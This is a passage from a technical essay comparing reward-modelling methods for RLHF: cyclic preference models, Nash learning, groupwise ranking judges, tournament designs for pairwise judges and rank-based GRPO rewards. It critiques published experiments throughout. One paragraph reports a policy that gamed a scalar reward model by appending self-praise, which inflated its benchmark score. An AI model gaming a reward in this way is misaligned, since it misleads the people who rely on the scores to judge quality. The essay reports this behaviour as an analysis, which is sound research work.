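A response with a high enough score r now beats every member of a cycle. The authors trained all three kinds of model on the same 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the model mostly has to pick the best of four responses:

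| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| GPM, better of two sizes | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| HRC, better of two sizes | 57.6% | 71.0% |

GPM's large lead over Bradley-Terry on the original RewardBench nearly disappears here. HRC's lead is consistent but small, and the paper's own variations put it in doubt. With the 8-billion-parameter model and the larger of the two sizes, removing either of two design features raised the average. The paper also cites HRC's better result on questions with several equally good answers, but for the larger model that lead is one question out of 102 (74.5% against 73.5%). Since the benchmark rewards picking correct answers and doesn't contain known cycles, a gain on it may simply reflect a more flexible model.

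### A policy that no other policy beats

Even a perfect model of a cycle doesn't say which response the policy should write. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the search for the best response with a game between two policies. Huang and colleagues state its objective as

max over π, min over π′ of P( π beats π′ )

where each policy writes a response to the same prompt and the preference model judges between them. In the 70% cycle, a policy that always writes A loses 70% of the time to one that always writes C. A policy that writes A, B and C a third of the time each wins exactly half the time against any rival, and no policy can guarantee more. If one response beats all others, always writing it is the solution, so the method needs no order but respects a clear winner.

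In training, the policy plays against itself. It samples several responses, and the algorithm increases a response's probability more if it has a higher average win rate against the others. This resembles GRPO with Borda counts as rewards. A cycle has no effect if the group contains A, B and C in equal numbers, since each wins half the time. But if the policy has drifted towards A, most groups contain mainly A, and C has a high win rate because it beats A. Training then pushes the policy back towards the mixture. However, the guarantee in Huang and colleagues' paper applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, not to the last one, which a developer would normally use.

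The equilibrium policy can also depend heavily on a nearly even comparison. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 51% of the time. The equilibrium policy produces C 78% of the time and A only 20%. If C's win rate against A drops to 49%, A beats both B and C, and the policy always produces A. This two-point difference is well within the noise of most preference data. A Bradley-Terry model would put A first in both cases. A KL penalty makes the shift less abrupt, but ignoring a weak cycle can still be safer than acting on it.

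Huang and colleagues' best results support the same conclusion. Their training method gives more weight to the ordinary scores and less to the cyclic part. The cyclic part's weight starts at zero and reaches only 42% of its normal level by the third round. With the smaller preference model, this method achieved a length-corrected win rate of 44.8% on AlpacaEval, 1.75 points higher than when both parts had full weight.

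### Are cycles worth the cost?

Cycles may be too rare or too weak to justify giving up a single score. In the Chatbot Arena votes, the best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, about 35 times less than in the 70% cycle. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 language models. Judges are also most inconsistent when responses are similar in quality, and choosing the worse response then does little harm.

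These averages can't rule out strong cycles on particular prompts, because cycles that run in opposite directions cancel out. To settle the question, the same people would have to judge the same few responses repeatedly. Counting cycles also understates the problem, since uneven attention can put the wrong response first without creating a cycle.

GPM and HRC add little computation, because they still read each response once. The larger drawback is that a response has a value only relative to particular other responses, which makes best-of-N and GRPO harder to interpret. For most reward models, showing each pair in both orders and repeating close comparisons looks like a better use of the money. When people disagree about values, a cyclic model can represent the disagreement, but one policy still has to serve everyone. In the blue-sky example, it would be more useful to find out whether the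 user wants a true explanation, a short answer or plain words.

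## Should responses be scored one at a time or ranked together?

A groupwise ranker reads all the responses to a prompt together and returns one order. Neither that order nor one made by sorting separate scores can contain a cycle, so the choice depends on which order is more accurate and how much compute each method takes. The usual arguments for reading responses together are about LLM judges that write an assessment and a score for each response in a separate call, and they apply only partly to scalar reward models.

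### Drifting standards and tied scores

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of the response's quality, the judge's leniency in that call and a random error. With separate calls, the judge may be lenient with one response and strict with another. In a joint call, the leniency is the same for every response, so it cancels out of the difference between any two scores. If two responses differ in quality by half a point, and leniency and error are normally distributed with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3, separate calls rank the two in the wrong order 27% of the time and a joint call does so 12% of the time.

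LLM judges disagree with themselves. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each on identical inputs and measured self-agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Self-agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the judges checked single summaries for factual errors, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose between two chatbots' conversations. So judges are still inconsistent when they compare responses side by side, but because the tasks differ, these results don't show that comparing is noisier than scoring.

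Some of the drift is easy to avoid. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, traced between 38% and 100% of the variation in repeated scores to the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A scalar reward model has no sampling noise because it generates no text. The study also found that each judge had its own bias, which repeated scoring did not remove. A constant bias doesn't change a ranking because it shifts every score equally.

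Scoring responses one at a time also produces ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had LLM judges score responses from 1 to 9. GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. But the judge's probabilities for the nine possible scores contain more information than the most likely score alone. Averaging the scores, weighted by those probabilities, picked the better response in about 70% of the tied pairs. It raised overall accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama, with each response still scored separately.

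### How GRRM ranks translations

*GRRM* gives an example of an error that is easy to miss in isolation. A Chinese menu offers a "seven-five discount", meaning customers pay 75% of the price. When DeepSeek-R1 read two English translations separately, it gave ten out of ten to both the wrong one, which offered 75% off, and the correct one, which offered 25% off. When it read them together, it gave the wrong one 1 and the correct one 10.

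GRRM takes a source text and a group of candidate translations. It writes a comparison of the candidates, ranks them (for example, A > B = C), and then gives each a score that must agree with the ranking.

Its developers started from Qwen2.5-7B and about 18,800 Chinese-English examples with two to four candidates each. Gemini-2.5-Pro read each group together and supplied the reference rankings and scores. After learning to imitate these, the model trained by reinforcement learning on the reward

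R = C · ( R_acc + R_score )

C is 1 if the model's scores agree with its own ranking and 0 otherwise. R_acc is the share of pairs that the model's scores order the same way as the reference scores, where a tie counts as correct only if the reference also has a tie. R_score compares the gaps between scores. A pair gets 1 if its gap matches the reference gap exactly, 0.6 if it is off by one, 0.2 if it is off by two, and 0 if it is off by more. Suppose the reference scores for three candidates are 9, 7 and 7, and the model gives 8, 7 and 6. The model orders two of the three pairs correctly, so R_acc is 0.67. The gaps get 0.6, 1 and 0.6, so R_score, their average, is 0.73 and the total reward is 1.40.

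The researchers tested ranking accuracy on five sets of translations with human ratings and on a hard set full of idioms and slang. In the hard set, the judge has to rank an expert's translation above the best of four machine translations.

| Judge | Reads at once | Five human-rated sets, average | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | One | 57.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | All | 66.4% | 88.9% |
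| DeepSeek-R1 | One | 52.6% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 64.9% | 81.8% |
| Trained 7B judge that writes reasoning | One | 50.6% | 38.4% |
| Trained 7B scalar reward model | One | 62.8% | 58.8% |
| GRRM (7B) | All | 62.5% | 73.9% |
| Random guessing | – | 39.1% | 44.7% |

The Gemini and DeepSeek rows are the cleanest evidence for joint reading because the same model judges in both conditions. However, the expert's translation is always the correct choice in the hard set, so every tie counts as an error, and judges that score translations separately often produce ties. Gemini gave the maximum score to 28–64% of translations, depending on the dataset, when it read them alone, and to 22–40% when it read them together. Some of the gain would probably disappear if the separate judges used averaged scores, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

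The comparisons between trained models do less to isolate the effect of judging responses together, because the models also differ in other ways. The 7B judge that reads one translation at a time learned from Gemini's separate scores, which are worse labels than the joint ones, and it was rewarded for matching those scores rather than for ranking. The scalar reward model learned from the same joint labels as GRRM and is just as accurate on the five human-rated sets. GRRM's lead over the scalar model comes entirely from the hard set, where GRRM also has the advantage of writing out its reasoning.

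Two existing evaluation models, MT-Ranker and COMET-poly, help separate these factors because they take a second translation as input but write no reasoning. They scored about 66% on the hard set, between the scalar model and GRRM. This suggests that including a second translation and writing out reasoning both help with difficult translations, although the two models also had different training data.

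### GRRM as a reward for training

The next test was whether GRRM's rankings train a better translator. The researchers used GRPO with groups of four translations, starting from a 7-billion-parameter policy that reasons before it translates. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the results out of 100:

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
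|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| 7B scalar reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| 7B judge reading one at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The large differences arise because the policy trained with either of the other rewards learned to answer in English when the task called for another language. GRRM was also trained only on Chinese-English examples, but a response in the wrong language stands out next to one in the right language. GRRM leads by about one point on translations into English, where this failure can't happen.

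The scalar model doesn't always fail this way. When the researchers trained a policy that translates without reasoning first, the scalar model and GRRM gave nearly equal results, with scores of 85.4 versus 85.2 into Chinese and 78.2 versus 78.9 into the other seven languages. The judge that reads one translation at a time failed again. The results are therefore strong evidence against that judge but only moderate evidence against scalar reward models.

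### A cleaner test of joint reading

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank six responses to a prompt in one call, with no special training. It ordered 86.8% of pairs correctly on MT-Bench, compared with about 83% when it scored each response separately and they averaged its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Both methods use the same judge, and averaging removes most ties, so three or four percentage points is probably a fairer estimate of how much a strong judge gains from reading ordinary chat responses together.

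Weaker judges may gain nothing from comparing responses. Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate on RewardBench when it scored responses separately (79.3%) than when it compared two at a time (74.2%). Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be capable enough to use the extra context.

Training can supply some of that ability. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rank whole lists according to a principle stated in the prompt, such as favouring concise answers. Its accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 73.2% when they split the training rankings into pairs. The comparison is fairly good because both sets of labels came from the same source, but the test consists of long lists, which favours the model trained on lists.

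### Ranking only the correct responses

In training on checkable answers, a program that checks only the final answer will reward a response that derives −11 and then gives the correct answer, 10, without explanation. *Prioritizing the Best* addresses this flaw with its Groupwise Ranking Reward. A judge, gpt-oss-20b, sorts the correct responses into tiers by the quality of their reasoning. The method then subtracts the average from each correct response's Borda count and adds the result, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, to the reward of 1 that the program gives the response.

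Suppose the policy writes eight responses, four of them correct, and the judge ranks A first, B and C tied in the middle, and D last. The total rewards are 1.5 for A, 1 each for B and C, 0.5 for D and 0 for each wrong response. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.79 for A, 0.89 for B and C, 0 for D and −0.89 for each wrong response. Without the judge, all four correct responses would have an advantage of 1. D's poor reasoning reduces its advantage to 0, but no wrong response can score higher than D. If fewer than two responses are correct, or the judge ties all the correct ones, the ranking changes nothing.

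The researchers measured how often the trained policy gave a correct answer that its reasoning supported. Averaged over five benchmarks, the rate was 47.4% with the program alone, 52.3% when the judge scored each response separately, and 54.7% when it ranked them together. Most of the improvement from separate scoring to joint ranking came from two of the benchmarks. Other ways of turning the tiers into rewards gave rates between 53.2% and 54.7%.

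Both versions use the same judge model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging responses together. Only the ranking prompt includes the correct answer. Wrong responses also receive the separate scores, which run from 0 to 1, so a wrong answer with excellent reasoning can receive as much reward as a correct answer with worthless reasoning, which joint ranking never allows.

The paper also tests whether joint ranking gives steadier rewards. The researchers sampled 500 prompts with eight responses each, and ran both methods four times on the same responses at a temperature of 0.7. The variance of a response's reward across the four runs averaged 0.026 with separate scoring and 0.016 with joint ranking, which is 38% lower.

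This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average appears to include wrong responses, which joint ranking always gives a reward of zero and so have no variance. If 38% of the responses were wrong, the variance among the correct ones would be 0.016 / 0.62 = 0.026, the same as with separate scoring. That share is plausible, since the starting policy gets about half of the benchmark questions wrong. Low variance also isn't valuable in itself, since a judge that always declared a tie would have none. A better test would count how often two correct responses switch order between runs.

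### What joint reading costs

Ranking sixteen responses of 2,000 tokens each together requires a prompt of at least 32,000 tokens. Attention computation in a standard transformer grows with the square of the length, so reading the responses together takes sixteen times as much of it as reading them separately. But the judge writes only one assessment instead of sixteen. GRRM's developers say that it uses less computation than a judge that writes about each translation separately, but more than a scalar model, which writes nothing. They also warn that its accuracy may fall for groups much larger than the ones it was trained on, which had at most four translations.

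The order in which responses are presented can also affect their ranking, and the size of the effect varies widely. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model put the first response shown in last place in 67% of lists when judging humour, but in only 4% in another setting. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found much less bias across 15,000 rankings of five responses. The response in each position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

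*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026), a study of recommender systems, found that reducing the overall advantage of some positions isn't enough to make rankings consistent. Shuffling the responses for each call stops the bias from always favouring the same response, but turns the bias into noise. Scoring responses separately with a written rubric has a similar weakness. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order of the rubric's entries changed the top response on 15–41% of prompts.

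Reading responses together can also exaggerate differences that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, made the losing answer in a pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then reversed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, separate scoring produced a tie at least 85% of the time, compared with at most 7% for direct comparison.

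Such tricks may affect separate scores less partly because those scores change little after any edit, including real improvements. Still, GRPO would amplify a ranking based only on tone as strongly as one based on quality. A groupwise ranker must be allowed to declare ties, and both GRRM and the Groupwise Ranking Reward allow this.

### A response's standing among its companions

A response's rank depends on the others in its group. In the blue-sky example, the bare mention of Rayleigh scattering (B) ranks first in a group with the false claim (C) and the non-answer (D), but last in a group of full explanations. Advantages computed from scalar scores also depend on the group. Reading the responses together adds the risk that A's presence changes the order of B and C, which can't happen when a model scores each response alone.

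Bakshi and colleagues tested four LLM judges for this kind of influence by checking whether adding an answer from a closely related model changed the odds between one of the original answers and an unrelated model's. It did when they pooled all prompts, but the effect was smaller within prompts, and only two of the judges showed it there. The other answers in a set therefore seem to matter less than the order of presentation, at least in groups of three.

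Ranks from different groups aren't comparable, even for the same prompt. If a developer has eight responses and samples eight more, a scalar reward model only has to score the new ones, because the old scores remain valid. A groupwise ranker has to compare all sixteen together. It also can't show that an entire group is bad, and the GRRM paper acknowledges that the best of several poor translations may get a high score. Scalar scores only partly solve this problem, since they have no fixed zero either.

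One compromise is to compare responses during training but score them separately afterwards. *IRPM* (2026) does this in much the same way as *PaTaRM*. The trained judge's score for a response doesn't depend on the other responses or their order, and a developer can store it. But each response still needs its own written assessment, and the judge scores it without the competing response that might have revealed a mistake like the one on the menu.

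## How many comparisons does it take to rank a group of responses?

A pairwise judge compares only two responses at a time, so a developer who wants to rank a group has to choose which pairs to compare. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so judging every pair takes 112,000 comparisons even in a small training run that goes through 1,000 prompts four times. Judges also tend to favour one position in the prompt, and showing each pair in both orders to correct for this doubles the number of calls.

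| Procedure for eight responses | Comparisons | Calls with both orders | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 1 |
| One shared anchor | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Single elimination, random draw | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 24 | 3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 28 | 6 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 28 | 4 |

The last column matters because comparisons within a round can run in parallel, but each round has to wait for the previous round's results.

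Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, and 15 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Finding the full order from wins and losses alone therefore takes at least 16 comparisons in the worst case, even with a perfect judge. Merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, never needs more than 17, but it doesn't recheck verdicts, so one mistake can put several responses in the wrong place. Every design in the table except all pairs uses fewer than 16 comparisons and therefore leaves part of the order undetermined.

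### What each design leaves open

Comparing every pair and counting wins gives the full order if the verdicts are consistent. The eight responses then have 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins. If the verdicts contain a cycle, some responses tie. One wrong verdict changes only two win counts, by one each, so the extra comparisons give some protection against noise.

The shared-anchor method compares one response, the anchor, with each of the other seven. The results divide those seven into responses better than the anchor and responses worse than it. If four are better and three are worse, 4! × 3! = 144 orders remain possible. If the anchor is the best response, 7! = 5,040 orders remain possible. A judge that scores both responses in each comparison can also provide an order within each of the two groups, but those scores come from separate calls, so the judge may have been more lenient in some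 than in others.

A knockout among eight responses with a perfect judge always finds the best one in seven comparisons, but 315 possible rankings still fit the results. If the draw is random, the second-best response meets the best before the final 43% of the time, and it can go out in the first round. Seeding reduces this problem. Each response is first compared against an anchor to get a rough order, and the draw then pairs the top seed with the bottom one and keeps the top two apart until the final. The four responses that lose in the first round still tie, and only their scores can separate them.

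Double elimination removes a response after two losses instead of one, so a good response can survive an unlucky draw or a wrong verdict. It also ranks the group more finely: the top four places go to one response each, and the remaining four responses form two tied pairs.

The Swiss system, used in chess, eliminates no responses. Each round pairs responses with the same number of wins so far. With eight responses, after three rounds one has three wins, three have two, three have one and one has none. A perfect judge gets the top and bottom right but sorts the six in between only roughly. The usual tie-break is the Buchholz score, which adds up the wins of each response's opponents.

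### ArenaRL's comparison of five designs

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies with all of these except the random knockout. The policies were agents, which work through a task in several steps and call tools such as map search.

To measure judge noise, an LLM judge first scored each response in a group separately, several times over, for one example prompt. A response's score varied between repeats about as much as scores varied between responses. If the noise is as large as the true spread in quality, and both are normally distributed, one round of scoring puts a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order. The measurement covers only separate scoring, so it doesn't show how much less noisy comparisons are.

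In the tournaments, the language model Qwen3-Max read two attempts at a task in both orders and scored each one. The anchor was the response that the policy writes when random sampling is turned off. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on examples of travel planning. Before reinforcement learning, its plans beat those of stronger commercial models 16.4% of the time, not counting ties. Training with groups of eight raised this win rate to:

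- 27.8% with the shared anchor
- 28.3% with the Swiss system
- 30.2% with double elimination
- 32.5% with seeded single elimination
- 32.9% with all pairs

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout is nearly as good as judging all pairs, with half the comparisons. But each design's overall score is an average over five kinds of task, with 50 test prompts each, and the top two designs lead the two that use the fewest comparisons only because of one task, searching for nearby places. On that task, the seeded knockout reached 69.9% and all pairs 66.3%, against 43.0% for the Swiss system and 41.3% for the anchor. On the other four tasks, the Swiss system averaged 24.6%, all pairs 24.5%, the anchor 24.4% and the seeded knockout 23.2%. The experiment is good evidence that any of these rankings can train a policy, but it only weakly supports choosing one over another.

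Doubling the number of responses per prompt seems to matter more than the choice of tournament. With 16 responses, the seeded knockout reached 41.8% and needs 30 comparisons, while judging all pairs would need 120.

Standard GRPO with separately scored responses stayed at 16.4%, but this isn't a fair comparison of pairwise judging and separate scoring. The separate scorer was given only the final answer, while the pairwise judge was also given the reasoning and tool calls, which the test judges assessed too. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two test judges. The judges' verdicts matched people's 73.9% of the time, which suggests the improvement is real but doesn't show how much of it comes from comparing responses.

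### One random opponent

For creative writing, *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the design that needs the fewest comparisons. It picks one response from the group at random and compares each of the others with it. A response that beats this reference gets an advantage of +1, and every other response, including the reference, gets −1.

In the blue-sky example, the rewards depend heavily on which response is drawn as the reference. If it is the false claim about the ocean (C), A and B get +1 and C and D get −1, as desired. If it is the non-answer (D), C also gets +1, and training reinforces the false claim. If it is A, all four get −1. A single draw is therefore a much cruder signal than the average over many draws, which follows the Borda count because a response that beats 70% of its rivals gets +1 about 70% of the time.

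To limit the damage, the method discards a prompt if the rewards are too lopsided. With groups of 16, it keeps the prompt only if between 4 and 12 responses beat the reference. With a consistent judge, it would therefore discard the prompt for 7 of the 16 possible references, wasting the computation spent on those groups.

The judge was a 32-billion-parameter model that writes a critique before scoring both responses. It agreed with 57.5% of human preferences on one set of creative writing, while the team's own scalar reward model, which had far more training data, agreed with 64.7%. Yet training with the judge produced a better policy. When both policies started from a model with no instruction tuning, the one trained with the judge's comparisons scored 3.84 on the team's writing test, and the one trained with the scalar model scored 2.83. The scalar-trained policy had learned to add long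 passages praising its own work, and some of its responses had turned into gibberish, but it still scored higher on a public benchmark, 8.87 against 8.29.

The gap was much smaller, 3.93 against 3.69, when training started from a fine-tuned model. Human evaluators compared those two policies on 166 prompts. They preferred the one trained with comparisons 28 times and the other 18 times, with 120 ties. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance nearly one time in five. The test scores came from a separate reward model rather than the training judge. But the two policies differed in their training algorithm as well as their judge, so Jia and colleagues can't attribute the difference to comparisons alone.

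### Repeating the knockout

Another way to deal with an unlucky draw is to repeat the tournament. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shuffles eight responses, runs a knockout and gives each response one point per win. It repeats this with new draws, adds up each response's points and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. Four tournaments take 28 comparisons, as many as judging every pair once.

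They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write research reports using web search, and scored it on Deep Research Bench, a set of such tasks:

| Reward | Comparisons per prompt | Score after one epoch | Score after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One knockout | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
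| Eight knockouts | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best method with separate scores | – | 42.79 | 50.71 |

The scores rise and fall as the number of repeats grows, even though more repeats should make the ranking steadily more accurate. Three knockouts gave the best policy in the table after one epoch and the worst after two. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training. Chance seems a simpler explanation, since each row comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge picks the best two of four responses at a time. After one epoch, three repeats of this version did worse than one, two or four.

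Qwen2.5-72B supplied the training rewards and also produced the scores in the table. To check for overfitting to this judge, the researchers had another model rescore a set of policies from the end of the first epoch, apparently those trained with groups of four. All four tournament policies scored higher (38.6 to 43.1) than the policies trained with all pairs (35.5) or with any kind of separate score (33.5 at best). Four repeats scored 43.1, compared with 38.7 for three. Three rounds of rescoring gave almost identical results, which rules out noise in the evaluation, but a second training run could still turn out differently.

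The number of calls is a poor guide to training time. Training took 88.6 hours with all pairs and 73.1 hours with four knockouts, although both made 28 calls per prompt. It took 59.7 hours with one knockout, which makes seven calls, but averaged only 11.5 hours with separate scoring, which is listed at eight. Most of that last difference must come from something other than the number of calls, perhaps the length of the responses the policies learned to write.

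### All pairs or fixed anchors

*RRC* goes back to judging every pair and uses each response's number of wins as its reward. This takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons for m responses, which grows with the square of m. The paper gives this formula but also describes the growth as m log m, which would be true of a sorting algorithm but not of judging every pair. For 64 responses, m(m − 1)/2 is 2,016 and m log₂ m is 384.

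The paper's alternative compares each response with n anchors, which a fixed reference policy generated before training. This takes m · n comparisons, which is fewer than comparing all pairs only if n is less than (m − 1)/2. For eight responses, the limit is three anchors. The main experiments use eight anchors, which take 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs would take 28. The advantages of fixed anchors are that the comparisons don't depend on one another and that the standard doesn't change as the policy improves.

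With an 8-billion-parameter policy and judge, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 35.8% when the reward was the judge's probability of preferring a response to a single reference. It was 38.7% with all pairs and 39.4% with anchors. Asking the judge about each pair eight times and taking the majority raised the last two figures to 40.0% and 41.3%. OpenAI models did the final judging, so the policies weren't graded by the judge used to train them.

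The extra calls don't seem to explain the improvement. In a test with a smaller judge, *RRC* gave the single-reference method as many calls as the ranking methods, but that method still reached at most 32.8%, compared with 36.4% for comparing all pairs. Comparing a response with several others therefore seems more useful than repeating one comparison.

### Reusing earlier responses

All the tournaments above discard their results after each training step. *RankBuffer* (2026) instead keeps an ordered list of earlier responses to each prompt. The judge reads the whole list along with one new response and decides where the new one belongs. If several new responses are assigned the same position, another judge call ranks them together.

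Suppose the list for the blue-sky prompt holds D, C and B, from worst to best, and the policy writes two full explanations and a new non-answer. The judge puts both explanations above B and the non-answer next to D. It then compares the two explanations in one more call, and the better one is added to the top of the list. When three or more responses fall in a gap between anchors, the method also adds one from the middle of that gap. It drops inner anchors that have had no new neighbours for three epochs. The lists started with four responses from a public dataset and grew to an average of about 7.5 responses after four epochs.

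The paper reran several other methods with the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the same judge and groups of eight responses. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, did best among those that scored each response separately.

| Method | Average over four benchmarks | Judge calls | Judge tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, separate scores | 53.4 | 31,231 | 24 |
| Tournament-GRPO, three knockouts | 56.8 | 84,000 | 157 |
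| ArenaRL, seeded knockout in both orders | 57.5 | 101,388 | 155 |
| All pairs, ranked by win rate | 56.4 | 103,035 | 188 |
| RRC, all pairs | 57.7 | 104,028 | 201 |
| RRC, seven fixed anchors | 51.6 | 218,914 | 201 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 36,861 | 89 |

*RankBuffer* beats DAPO by 3.83 points and comes within half a point of the best method while using less than half as many judge tokens as that method. It makes about nine calls per group, hardly more than it would take to score each response once. It still uses 3.7 times as many tokens as DAPO, mainly because each call that places a new response includes the whole list.

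The paper lists exactly the same token count for both *RRC* rows, although one has twice as many calls, so at least one of the counts is probably wrong. The claim about token use doesn't depend on them, because 89 million is also less than half of the 188 million tokens that the other all-pairs method used with almost the same number of calls.

Those two all-pairs methods collect the same comparisons and differ mainly in how they turn wins into rewards, yet their averages are 1.3 points apart. Chance may therefore explain the smaller differences between the seeded knockout, *RankBuffer* and the better all-pairs method. A seeded knockout judged in both orders takes about as many calls as judging all pairs once. With 28 calls, a developer can judge 14 pairs in both orders to cancel position bias or judge every pair once, and neither option is clearly better in these results.

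Fixed anchors did worse here than separate scoring, the opposite of the result in *RRC*. The anchors in the rerun came from a public dataset instead of a reference policy, and the policy probably improved beyond them. Once every response beats all seven anchors, every response gets the same reward. The lists in *RankBuffer* grew mostly at the top and in the upper gaps, which fits this explanation. Freezing the lists after the first epoch lowered the average from 57.3 to 55.0. But in a version whose lists started with the policy's own responses, freezing them raised the average from 55.3 to 56.5, so the evidence for constant updating is mixed.

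The experiment has two limitations. Qwen3-30B, the model that judged the responses in training, also judged all four benchmarks, so the scores partly measure how well each policy learned to produce responses that this model rates highly. The lists also grow only if training reuses prompts. In a run that uses each prompt once, every response would be compared only with the initial anchors.

### Choosing pairs for people to label

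Human judgments are slower and more expensive than calls to a judge, so the choice of pairs matters more. Comparing every pair of 50 responses to one prompt would take 1,225 judgments, while six Swiss rounds take 150, and 25 annotators can work at once in each round. A complete ranking would need at least 215 judgments even from perfect annotators, so the six rounds give only an approximate ranking.

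Swiss pairing makes good use of labels because it soon matches responses of similar quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the gap between two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. This is 0.25 when the responses are evenly matched, 0.20 when the better one wins 73% of the time, and 0.05 when it wins 95% of the time, so one even comparison gives about as much information as five of the most lopsided ones.

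Active selection applies the same idea one label at a time. After each label or small batch, the team refits the scores and then requests a label for the pair whose order is least certain. Close pairs need many more labels than clear ones. A majority vote needs 3 labels to be right 95% of the time if the better response wins 88% of comparisons, 11 if it wins 73%, and about 65 if it wins 60%.

Suppose eight responses have scores one point apart, so each beats the next 73% of the time. Collecting 11 labels for each of the 28 pairs takes 308 labels, but collecting them only for the seven pairs of neighbours in the ranking takes 77. Identifying the neighbours takes some extra labels, though far fewer than the 231 saved. Nearly even pairs should have a limit on how many labels they get, since it matters little which of two almost equal responses ranks higher.

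An annotator can also add a new response to an existing ranking by binary search, comparing it first with the middle response, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This places a ninth response among eight in at most four comparisons, and a fifty-first among fifty in at most six. Choi and colleagues similarly built their ranked lists for robot training by inserting clips one at a time. However, an early mistake puts the response in the wrong half, and later comparisons can't correct it.

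Selective pairing makes raw win rates misleading, because strong responses are mostly compared with other strong responses. The final ranking should therefore use Bradley-Terry scores, which account for the strength of the responses each one was compared with.

Close pairs are the right choice for ranking a fixed set, but not always for training a reward model, which has to learn which features make a response better. Comparing two responses with nearly the same features gives little information about that. Suppose the score is a single feature multiplied by an unknown weight. The information a comparison gives about the weight is then proportional to g² · p(1 − p), where g is the gap between the two scores and p is the probability that the better response wins. This is greatest when g is about 2.4, where p is 92%. A comparison at that gap gives 2.2 times as much information as one at a gap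 of 1.

This helps explain why reward models learned so little from pairs of middle-ranked responses in the simulations by Sun and colleagues. A team training a reward model should therefore start with pairs whose responses differ clearly, and compare close pairs only when it needs the exact order of particular responses.

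## What happens to the policy when scores are replaced by ranks?

GRPO needs a number for every response, so a ranking has to become a set of rewards before it can train a policy. The usual map spaces the rewards evenly, from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst:

reward = (G − rank) / (G − 1)

Here G is the size of the group and the best response has rank 1. In a group of four, the rewards are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. Each reward is the fraction of the other responses that the response beats, so this is the Borda count again. A developer can also apply the same map to a scalar reward model's scores by sorting them and ignoring the gaps. The idea is older than RLHF for chatbots. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaced numerical rewards with ordered tiers, which show that one outcome is better than another but not by how much.

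| Scores | Advantages from scores | Advantages from ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.10 | 0.61, 0.58, 0.55, −1.73 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 12, 2, 0, −1 | 1.69, −0.24, −0.63, −0.82 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (all correct) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

In the first row, three responses are almost equally good and one is terrible. Training on the scores reinforces all three good ones. Training on the ranks pushes down the third-best, which is only 0.02 below the best, and pushes down the terrible one less than training on the scores does. Suppose again that these four responses are the only possible ones, all equally likely, and that training takes one small step. If the scores are right, training on the ranks achieves 79% of the possible gain.

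Some of this averages out across groups, since the next group may contain weaker responses, and training then reinforces a response like the third. But ranks don't show how bad the worst response is, so a last-place answer gets the same reward whether it is dangerous or slightly dull.

### When the gaps are wrong

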